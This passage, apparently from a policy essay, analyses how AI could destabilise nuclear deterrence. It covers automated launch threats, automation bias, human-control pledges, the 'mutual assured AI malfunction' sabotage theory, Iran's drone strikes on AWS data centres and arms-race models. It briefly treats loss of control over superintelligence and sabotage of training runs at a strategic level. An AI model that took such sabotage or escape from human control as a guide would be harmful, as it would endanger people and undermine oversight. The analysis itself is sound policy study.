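Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer came closer to such a test in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). They ran a wargame in which 580 players, including military officers, government officials and academics from around the world, worked in teams during a crisis between nuclear-armed states. They varied whether a team had an exploit, a way to break into the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether its own system had a weakness that an enemy might use.

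Teams that worried about their own systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but the weakness in those systems did encourage pre-delegation and automation, as Horowitz's theory predicts. The bigger danger came from teams with an exploit. Many of them used it, and it seems to have made them overconfident about attacking the enemy's nuclear forces. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

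The players knew that nobody would die, which may have made them bolder than real leaders. The game was also about cyberattacks, so it is only an analogy for AI that threatens a nuclear force in other ways. Even so, it suggests that a lagging state might loosen control over its weapons because it feels exposed, and that a leading state might attack because it feels sure of success.

### Automation as a threat

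A state could also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent. A computer would carry out a nuclear threat even if doing so could be suicidal, unless somebody programmed it not to. A leader who hands the decision to a machine can no longer back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. In another, he threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon and kept control of the decision to launch. In the last, he announced that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the NATO attack.

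The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public. All of them read the vague threat, and then each explicit threat was shown to about half of them. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it rose from 35 percent after the vague threat to 56 percent after an explicit one. Support for defying Putin fell from 54 to 45 percent.

Automation added to the effect. Respondents put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when a computer would decide than when Putin would, and the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher. With a computer deciding, 20 percent strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11 percent with Putin deciding.

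The wording may have exaggerated the difference, because one sentence stressed that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The researchers removed that sentence for a second experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but it no longer made them significantly less willing to defy Russia.

The third experiment, in October 2024, involved 117 members of Parliament. Each read all three versions, with the two explicit threats in random order.

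| MPs' answers | Vague threat | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying it, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more believable than the one Putin controlled. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. The experiment did not test either explanation.

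These results are modest evidence that automation can strengthen a threat. The scenario also made the threat easier to believe than it would be in reality, because respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a government would struggle to prove that its system was on. It is unlikely to show an enemy the source code, and if such threats work, it has good reason to bluff about having automated its response.

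A real system would also be dangerous to the state that switched it on. Suppose it fired at every alarm from the imaginary warning system above. The chance of at least one false alarm would be about 0.3 percent over a 30-day crisis and about 3.6 percent over a year. The leader would be accepting that risk of accidental nuclear war in exchange for a somewhat better chance of being believed.

### Whether AI could buy time instead

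AI might also make warning safer. If software recognised a missile launch sooner, leaders would have more time to consult and to wait for data from other sensors. Horowitz thinks this could reduce the pressure to act on a false warning. Software also doesn't make mistakes from fatigue, as people do on long night shifts.

The benefit depends on having fewer false alarms as well as faster warnings. If AI cut false alarms tenfold, to one day in 100,000, an alarm on an ordinary day would be real about 9 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. Ten out of every 11 alarms would still be false, and somebody would have to identify them.

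People may be worse at this when a machine is usually right. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it did not flag, and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. This excessive trust in machines is called automation bias. Horowitz gives a military example from 2003, when American Patriot missile crews fired on friendly aircraft that their system had misidentified.

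There is also unusually little data on real nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to train an AI warning model largely on simulated ones. The model might fail in a situation that the simulations left out, and an enemy might feed it false signals. Two models trained on the same simulations could fail in the same situations, in which case a second alarm would be much weaker confirmation than it seemed.

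Horowitz replies that armed forces know about these problems. He argues that they want weapons that work and test them carefully, and that leaders dislike giving up control. This is a good reason to doubt that a secure nuclear power will let a machine launch its missiles. The argument is weaker for a state that fears decapitation, because his theory predicts that such a state will accept more risk.

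AI is most likely to give leaders more time to decide if a state uses it to add another independent check on alarms and leaves the minutes saved for people to deliberate. A lagging state needs those minutes most, but it may have fewer satellites to check an alarm and less time to test the software. It may also use the minutes to launch faster.

### Promises to keep a human in control

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States declared that a human would take part in all actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about their use. France and Britain made a similar commitment that year, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to a Lawfare podcast, Trump had not withdrawn from that agreement as far as anyone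 knew.

Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such an agreement would cover more than nuclear weapons, but Bessent did not explain what counts as major. A drone attack on a radar might seem minor to the side that ordered it, even if the other side also used the radar to detect nuclear missiles.

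The Chinese account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find the agreement in any of the written statements released after the talks. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). After the trip, Trump also announced "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

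Putin joined Trump and Xi in a separate declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks. Russia, which has the best-known history of automated retaliation, did not join the reported understanding on military AI.

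The promises also cover only part of the process. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning their use, monitoring the situation, making decisions and carrying them out. The Biden–Xi agreement covers only the decision, so AI could still detect the supposed attack, estimate the enemy's intentions and draw up the list of responses. The American declaration of 2022 covers more because it includes actions that inform the president, but a human can take part in those merely by forwarding the software's output.

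The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) argues that existing initiatives do too little about software that advises commanders or about autonomous conventional weapons, both of which could lead to nuclear escalation. The association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure might simply choose from options an algorithm had generated. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders could come to depend on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must remain with people.

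It is unclear how such promises become working rules. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command. Futurism reported his remarks along with an official's assurance that the administration supports human control.

None of these promises restricts high alert, launch on warning or pre-delegation. A state could keep all of them and still leave a leader three minutes to judge an alarm, or give a frightened officer authority to fire. A declaration by a group of Nobel laureates, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, went further. It called on nuclear states to allow more time for decisions and to require at least two people for any decision to use nuclear weapons.

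A second person could catch a mistake that the first missed, though both might trust the same faulty software. More time to decide would do more to prevent a launch on a false alarm, but a state can safely wait only if its weapons and command system can survive an attack. Horowitz expects the states least sure that theirs would survive to be the least willing to give up automatic launch.

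## Attacking the rival's AI programme

A state that cannot catch up with a rival's AI may try to slow the rival down. An AI programme depends on chips, electricity, data centres and skilled staff, so the state could use spies, export bans, malware or missiles against it. These methods differ greatly in how long they would delay the rival and how likely they are to start a war.

### How much time an attack could gain

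There is very little direct evidence on how long an attack would delay a modern AI programme. The estimates below are rough inferences from past cases and from how long it takes to build the things an attacker might destroy.

| Action | What it does | Time it might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Copies the rival's models or methods | Up to the length of the lag, once |
| Supply disruption | Cuts off chips, machinery or materials | Months, or longer if it lasts |
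| Cyber sabotage | Spoils a training run or damages equipment | Days to months |
| Attack on a data centre | Destroys chips, power or cooling | Weeks to a year or two for each site |
| Attack on a chip plant | Stops the production of new chips | Several years |

Espionage can narrow the gap between rivals, though it does not slow the leader. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, so a spy who copied the best American model could gain China at most that much time, and China would still need enough chips to run it. The next American model would open the gap again. Spies can also tell a government how close its rival is to a breakthrough, which it would want to know before trying more violent measures.

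The United States, which leads in AI, already uses export controls to disrupt China's supply of chips. It has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, yet Chinese models are only months behind, so a large shortage of chips has so far caused a fairly small delay. A lagging state has less to withhold. China could restrict exports of rare earths and other materials, but chips already in American data centres would keep working.

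Cyber sabotage could corrupt a model during training. Developers regularly save copies of the model, so if they notice the damage after ten days, they can go back to a copy from before the attack and lose little more than ten days' work. They could lose far more if nobody notices the damage. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a cyberattack that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. It wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009. American officials thought it had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years, while some outside experts thought the delay was much shorter.

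Physical attacks do more lasting damage. Many large data centres take years to build, though Elon Musk's xAI said it built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The owner of a destroyed site must also replace its chips. Chip plants take even longer to build. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024.

The size of the American lead in computing is a further obstacle. An attacker would have to destroy about 94 percent of American AI computing power to bring the United States down to China's level. Destroying half would still leave the United States with eight times as much as China. An attacker could do better by hitting only the few sites where a company was training its most advanced model, but it would have to know which sites those were.

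An attack may also make the victim more determined. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. According to the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, Iraq responded by starting a larger, secret weapons programme. A government whose data centres came under attack might likewise spend more on AI and hide its programme better.

### Why a declining state might fight now

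In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon asked why states fight when war is so destructive. Two governments that roughly agree on who would win could divide whatever they are disputing accordingly and avoid the losses of war.

Such a bargain can fail when one state is growing stronger, because the rising state can demand better terms later. It may promise not to, but no court could hold it or its future leaders to the promise. The declining state may then prefer to fight while its chances are still good. For example, even if an American president sincerely promised never to use AGI to coerce China, Chinese leaders would still have to worry about the next president.

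Robert Powell gave a general condition for this problem in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). In simplified notation, the declining state will fight if:

*D* + *δR* > *V*

- *V* is the value today of everything in dispute, now and in the future.
- *D* is what the declining state can expect from fighting now, after the costs of war.
- *R* is what the rising state can expect from fighting in the next period, after the costs of war.
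- *δ* (delta) is how much a benefit in the next period counts today, from 0 for nothing to 1 for its full value.

The rising state will not settle for less than *R* once it is stronger. The declining state can therefore get at most *V* − *δR* from peace, and if *D* is larger than that, no bargain can satisfy both states.

Suppose *V* is 100 and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning today, so *D* is 60 − 10, or 50. It expects an AI breakthrough to give its rival an 80 percent chance of winning within a year, so *R* is 80 − 10, or 70. If *δ* is 0.95, *δR* is 66.5, and the declining state can get at most 33.5 from peace, which is less than the 50 it expects from fighting now.

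The result changes if power shifts more slowly. If the rival's chance of winning rises only from 40 to 50 percent in the year, *R* is 40, and peace can yield as much as 62. The declining state will probably lose just as much power in the end, but never enough in a single year to make war worthwhile.

Higher costs also favour peace. With the original shift in power and a war that costs each side 30, *D* falls to 30, while peace can yield 52.5. A nuclear war could cost so much more than everything in dispute that even complete surrender would be better than fighting. Nuclear-armed states therefore rarely have grounds for a preventive war unless one expects to lose its second-strike capability.

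Powell's condition fits an all-out war better than an attack on an AI programme. It assumes that fighting settles the dispute, whereas sabotage mostly delays the rival, and the attacker may then face the same choice again. But the attacker loses much less from sabotage than from war, at least if the victim does not retaliate, so a state might try it even when the condition for war does not hold.

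### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known theory of such sabotage. It argues that if one state tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, its rivals would fear that the state might use the system to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They would therefore try to sabotage the project. Knowing this, the paper argues, no state would dare to try building superintelligence alone.

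They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. The attacks they describe escalate from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then strikes on data centres. To make the arrangement safer, they want governments to discuss these steps in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a wider war. They also recommend building large data centres away from cities and holding inspections that could distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary commercial AI.

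*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that the theory makes two claims. The first is a prediction that threats of sabotage will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. The second is a recommendation to try to bring this about, on the grounds that the safest path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together while each can sabotage the other. The prediction could be right even if the recommendation is wrong.

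IAPS breaks the prediction into three steps, all of which must hold. China must expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, it must be willing to attack to prevent this, and the United States must then back down rather than risk a world war. If each step had an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones had, the prediction would have only a 51 percent chance of holding.

The last step depends on how much the leader would lose from sabotage. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the leader and a failed bid loses it 20 in wasted chips and time. The leader should try unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 83 percent. If sabotage also brought a war that lost the leader a further 200, a chance above about 31 percent would deter it. This is a serious difficulty for MAIM, because states can easily believe that a rival would tamper with a training run, but that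 threat is too mild to deter much. A threat to bomb dozens of data centres would deter more if states believed it, but they are less likely to.

### How the threat could fail

Critics at RAND doubt that a state could carry out the threat. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) soon responded to the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later summarised their objections and proposed an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He writes that neither the United States nor China could destroy the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

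Hendrycks and his co-authors put more weight on cyberattacks than on bombing. A saboteur could ruin a project without disabling every data centre, but dispersal weakens cyberattacks too. A developer with several sites can move its work when one fails and keep copies of its model on offline computers. The attacker might delay the project by a few weeks and lose its secret access to the network once the developer found the intrusion.

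A government would also have to detect the danger in time. Analysts can use satellite images to estimate how much power a data centre uses, but not to determine whether its computers are running a shopping website or training a superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* answers that AI companies have such weak security that spies could learn a great deal by breaking into employees' phones and messaging systems. That may well be true today, but if companies took MAIM's threat of sabotage seriously, they would tighten their security, and governments could lose the intelligence that MAIM depends on.

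Even a government that knew everything about its rival's programme would have to decide when to act. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold, because he expects superintelligence to come through many small steps and to arrive earlier in some fields than in others. Hendrycks and his co-authors single out an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without human involvement. This is the clearest red line anyone has proposed, but a company could approach it gradually by giving people less and less to do. It could also keep a few people nominally in charge and claim it had never crossed the line.

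Rapid AI progress makes this worse. If a project took three months to get from fully automated research to superintelligence, and a rival needed two months to confirm this, the rival would have one month to decide and attack, which would be too late unless it was already prepared. Mazarr adds that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could prevent the attack, so MAIM may encourage a state to race faster and hide more. A nervous rival might also attack too early on bad information, and the RAND critics warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

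Mazarr thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first. MAIM relies on each side being willing and able to strike first, so it requires data centres to stay vulnerable. A nuclear power deters an attack on itself, whereas under MAIM a state would threaten war over research that its rival considers legal and may believe is harmless.

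*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage. It argues that the urge to sabotage would exist even if MAIM had never been proposed, and that the choice is between a chaotic version of this contest and one with agreed rules. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM is reckless. It does less to answer the charge that sabotage would not work, since wanting to attack gives a state no new means of doing so.

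The victim's response is the least certain part of the theory. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to prevent an attack on an AI programme: protect it so that the attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival benefits such as shared technology. Threats work poorly against covert attacks, because the victim may not know whom to punish or may mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault. After a missile strike, the victim would have little doubt about who was responsible and might feel obliged to respond in kind.

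### How likely an attack is

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is the most systematic assessment so far. Burdette and Demelash, who both work with RAND, study the politics of AGI and take its technical possibility as given. They identify four variables that affect the risk of a preventive attack. The table also applies each variable to the United States and China today.

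| Variable | An attack is more likely if | United States and China today |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | It looks large, sudden and permanent | The American lead in models is a matter of months, and nobody knows what AGI would add |
| Effectiveness of an attack | A few vulnerable sites matter most | There are hundreds of possible targets |
| Cost of an attack | The victim can't do much in return | Both have nuclear weapons |
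| Inevitability of conflict | Leaders expect war or extreme demands anyway | The rivalry is deep, but the two governments are talking about AI |

Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting AGI first. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same judgement.

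That finding counts against the expectation that the lagging state will attack, but it makes sense. A state with a monopoly on AGI may think its new weapons allow it to attack with few losses, while a lagging state would be attacking a stronger opponent. The history of monopolies is mildly reassuring. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly, although some Americans suggested it. In the early 1960s it also considered attacking China's nuclear programme, but decided against it.

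Leaders' beliefs matter as much as the technology. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the RAND study as finding that the danger of war is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these to come quickly and to last. Clark infers that persuading politicians of the power of advanced AI could make war more likely. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a lagging state may think it still has time to catch up.

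A RAND exercise provides some evidence of this effect. In the sessions described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants advised the American government after an imagined breakthrough to AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first state to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. The exercise did not assign these beliefs at random, so more hawkish participants may have been more likely to hold them. Uncertainty can also discourage aggression, because a leader who can't tell how large or how close the danger is may hesitate to take a great risk, as RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes.

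Chinese leaders do not currently seem to hold the beliefs that would make an attack most likely. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is less central to AI in China than in Silicon Valley. The Chinese military researchers who fear for their country's missiles worry about sensors and interceptors, which an attack on an AI laboratory would not remove.

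Some Americans have discussed an attack more openly, even though the United States is ahead. The CNAS report recommends that officials rehearse deciding whether and how to block a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China develops AGI first. Its author, Jacob Stokes, lists strikes on Chinese data centres as an option to consider, but warns that they could lead to a general war. A think tank's recommendations are not American policy, but a Chinese planner who reads the report has a new reason to hide and protect China's data centres.

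Game theory offers a more pessimistic view. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In an illustrative game of this kind, each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by choosing sabotage, regardless of what the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3.

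MAIM predicts that the threat of sabotage will make sabotage itself unnecessary, but in Root's model the sabotage happens. That result follows from the payoffs in a simple prisoner's dilemma, which leaves out the chance that sabotage starts a war. Root then adds AGI-based "wonder weapons", repeated encounters and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of the AI or its spread to others.

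*The Manhattan Trap*, a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, uses similar reasoning to argue against racing to build superintelligence. A government that races must believe that the winner will gain a decisive military advantage, and must assume that its rival is rational and understands this. But such a rival would have a strong reason to attack before it lost the race. The beliefs that justify the race therefore also imply that it could cause a war. The paper adds that haste makes the winner more likely to lose control of its own system, and concludes that cooperation would serve both states better.

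The argument is strong for anyone who accepts both premises, but a government can reject one of them. It might think its rival too cautious to attack a nuclear power, or expect to finish before the rival notices. If Fearon is right that AGI will not overturn nuclear deterrence, the winner gains no decisive advantage over a nuclear power. There is then much less reason to race or to attack preventively, provided leaders believe him.

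### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

No state is known to have bombed a data centre to slow a rival's AI research. The nearest case came on 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, when Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone landed nearby, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud company.

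AWS divides its UAE region into three zones so that customers can keep working if one fails, but the attack knocked out two. Banks, payment systems and other businesses lost service, according to Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Water used to put out fires caused some of the damage, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*. Services were still disrupted on 11 March, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). A few drones had thus caused at least ten days of trouble.

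Iran's motive is only partly clear. The drones were part of a much larger attack on Gulf states, which followed American and Israeli strikes that had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the day before. Reuters' *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities* (2026) reports that Iran also hit airports, ports and residential areas. Iranian state media then said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain centre because it supported the American military, according to Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). That may be the real reason, or Iran may have come up with a military justification after the damage was done. Amazon said that a drone landed near the building, which could have been the target or could have been hit by an attack on something else.

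The American military runs the unclassified version of Anthropic's AI model Claude on AWS, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but it has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations. No one has shown that the damaged centres ran military AI. Weakening American military computing was one stated motive for one of the three attacks, but there is no evidence that Iran was trying to delay the development of more advanced AI.

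Iran later broadened its threats when its Revolutionary Guards said they would respond to attacks on Iran by targeting American companies in the region, naming Microsoft, Apple, Google and Meta. A day later, Amazon's centre in Bahrain was reportedly hit again, according to Verdict's *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*. The threats and the strike also look like retaliation and pressure on the United States, and the Guards named companies whose main business in the region has little to do with military AI.

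The case shows that data centres are fragile and that a government at war will attack them. It is much weaker evidence of whether China or Russia would start a war by doing so. Iran was already under attack, has no nuclear weapons, and hit targets a short flight away in countries that host American forces. The most important American AI sites are thousands of kilometres from any enemy launcher. Distance may not protect them completely, since Ukraine attacked bombers deep inside Russia with drones it had smuggled in by lorry. But a few smuggled drones could not disable hundreds of sites.

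### Riding out a rival's breakthrough

The main alternative to threatening an AI programme is to make an attack on it pointless. Frelinger and Mueller propose this for the United States in an April 2026 RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The name refers to riding out a nuclear attack, as a state with a secure second strike can do, and they want something similar for AI.

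Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that neither sabotage nor bombing could stop its progress. It would also develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly, so that a rival's breakthrough would not leave it defenceless. The strategy aims to avoid a disaster whoever is ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it down, and it does not depend on correctly guessing when AGI will arrive.

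Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", overlaps with this. He would add formal promises by America and China not to attack each other's AI programmes, better intelligence about the other side's progress, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, which is the problem Fearon identified in 1995. Resilience has the advantage over promises that a state can build it without trusting its rival.

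The RAND study that Clark quotes recommends dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, but spreading them out would cost more and might slow training. Companies build very large sites partly because chips work together more easily when they are close to each other. Spare data centres could also look like preparation for a sprint to superintelligence, because a company can use backup chips to train a larger model whenever it likes.

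Resilience is also incompatible with MAIM. Hendrycks and his co-authors want each side's most dangerous projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage, whereas Frelinger and Mueller want American AI to survive an attack. The choice depends partly on which danger seems worse. If a state is about to lose control of a superintelligence, its rivals may need to stop it, and hardening would make that more difficult. If the greater danger is a war started by a false report about a data centre, hardening is better. The second danger seems more pressing for now, because nobody can yet define a clear red line or reliably see when a rival has crossed it.

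For a lagging state, the part of the strategy that counters new weapons may matter more than the part that protects data centres. In the example of Powell's condition, the declining state fights because it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise from 40 to 80 percent. If decoys, quieter submarines or better air defences could hold that chance to 60 percent, *R* would fall from 70 to 50. The declining state could then get as much as 52.5 from peace, slightly more than the 50 it could expect from fighting. American data centres that could survive an attack would lower *D*, because China would gain less by attacking them, but they would not lower *R*. If China still feared for its nuclear weapons, it would have to find security by other means.

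## How these responses can escalate a crisis

A lagging state can describe almost all of its responses as precautions. It adds warheads so that some will survive an attack, moves launchers so that nobody can find them, and jams satellites to keep the launchers hidden. Its rival cannot easily tell whether the state is preparing to defend itself or to attack. These measures can bring two nuclear powers closer to war over years, through an arms race, or within days, during a crisis.

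### How one build-up justifies another

The United States, Russia and China show signs of being in an arms-race spiral, in which each government arms because the others have. Fear of AI could now intensify the spiral, although it began for other reasons.

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that it expired on 5 February 2026. This left the two largest arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). The treaty had never covered China.

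China's growth was one reason nothing replaced New START. According to Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START*, Washington insisted that any successor include China, which refused because its arsenal is much smaller. Relations between Washington and Moscow were also poor, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine.

The United States could deploy more weapons without making new warheads, because it has about 1,930 usable ones in storage. If its planners wanted to aim two warheads at each of China's new silos without taking any from the force aimed at Russia, they would need to bring 640 out of storage. The deployed force would then grow from 1,770 to about 2,410. Russia could not tell whether the extra warheads were meant for Chinese silos or its own, so it might deploy more as well. If it did, China would face larger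 deployed forces in both countries.

Missile defence adds to the escalation. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", the South China Morning Post reported. Days later, Xi and Putin said that Trump's Golden Dome shield threatened strategic stability, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026). Nuclear testing may be the next step in this escalation. In October 2025, shortly before an earlier meeting with Xi, Trump ordered the United States to resume testing, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026).

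How far a spiral goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. In a simplified version of a model by the English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson, China adds 100 warheads, the United States adds *a* warheads for every new Chinese one, and China adds *b* for every new American one. If *a* × *b* is less than 1, the reactions shrink and China's total increase settles at:

100 / (1 − *a* × *b*)

If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the race ends after China has added about 133 warheads and the United States about 67. If both are 1.2, the two countries take turns adding 100, 120, 144, 173 and so on, and the race continues until one country runs out of money or the two sign a treaty.

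Nobody has reliable values for *a* and *b*, because governments also respond to budgets and lobbying. But AI could well raise them, since a government that cannot tell how fast its rival's software is improving will probably buy more weapons than it needs.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

An arms race affects how vulnerable each side feels when a crisis begins, though it does not cause a war by itself. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the danger in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with the example of a householder who meets a burglar at night. Both have guns, and both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may shoot because he can guess what the householder is thinking.

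The same reasoning could push a government into a pre-emptive attack. Let *p* be the chance, as the government sees it, that the enemy will strike first. *C1* is the cost of a war that the government starts, and *C2* is the cost of a war in which the enemy strikes first. If peace costs nothing, waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *C2*, while striking costs *C1* for certain. Striking therefore looks better when:

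*p* × *C2* > *C1*

If *C1* is 80 and *C2* is 100, the government should strike only if it thinks an enemy attack is more than 80 percent likely. Now suppose its weapons become so vulnerable that an enemy first strike would leave it helpless. *C2* then rises to 400, and the threshold falls to 20 percent.

Each government's fear can increase the other's. If both would strike first at a 20 percent chance of being attacked, and both put the chance at 10 percent, neither wants to strike. But each knows that the other is also afraid, and may raise its estimate to 15 percent for that reason alone. Once the other government realises this, it has reason to raise its own estimate.

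The responses in the earlier sections affect these quantities in different ways.

| Lagging state's response | Effect on the lagging state | Effect on the leading state |
|---|---|---|
| More hidden launchers | Lowers *C2*, so it can afford to wait | Raises *C1*, because more weapons would survive its attack |
| Higher alert | Lowers *C2* | Raises *p*, because the same steps would precede an attack |
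| Blinding sensors | Lowers *C2* if the launchers stay hidden | Raises both *p* and *C2* |
| Threatening early nuclear use | Does not protect its weapons | Raises *p* |

The threshold falls from 80 to 20 percent only if *C1* stays at 80, which assumes that striking first would spare the lagging state most of the damage. That assumption often fails. China could not destroy the American submarines at sea, so a Chinese first strike would bring devastating retaliation. If *C1* were 390 and *C2* were 400, the threshold would be 97.5 percent, however vulnerable China's missiles were. A leading state that believed it could destroy most of its rival's weapons would have a much lower *C1*, so the state that is ahead may be more tempted to strike first.

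The condition also leaves out options other than striking or waiting, such as offering a concession, checking a warning or using one weapon to frighten the enemy. It omits the losses that peace may bring, such as defeat in a war or the loss of a province. It also treats *p*, the chance that the enemy attacks, as fixed, although a government's own preparations can raise it.

### Entanglement

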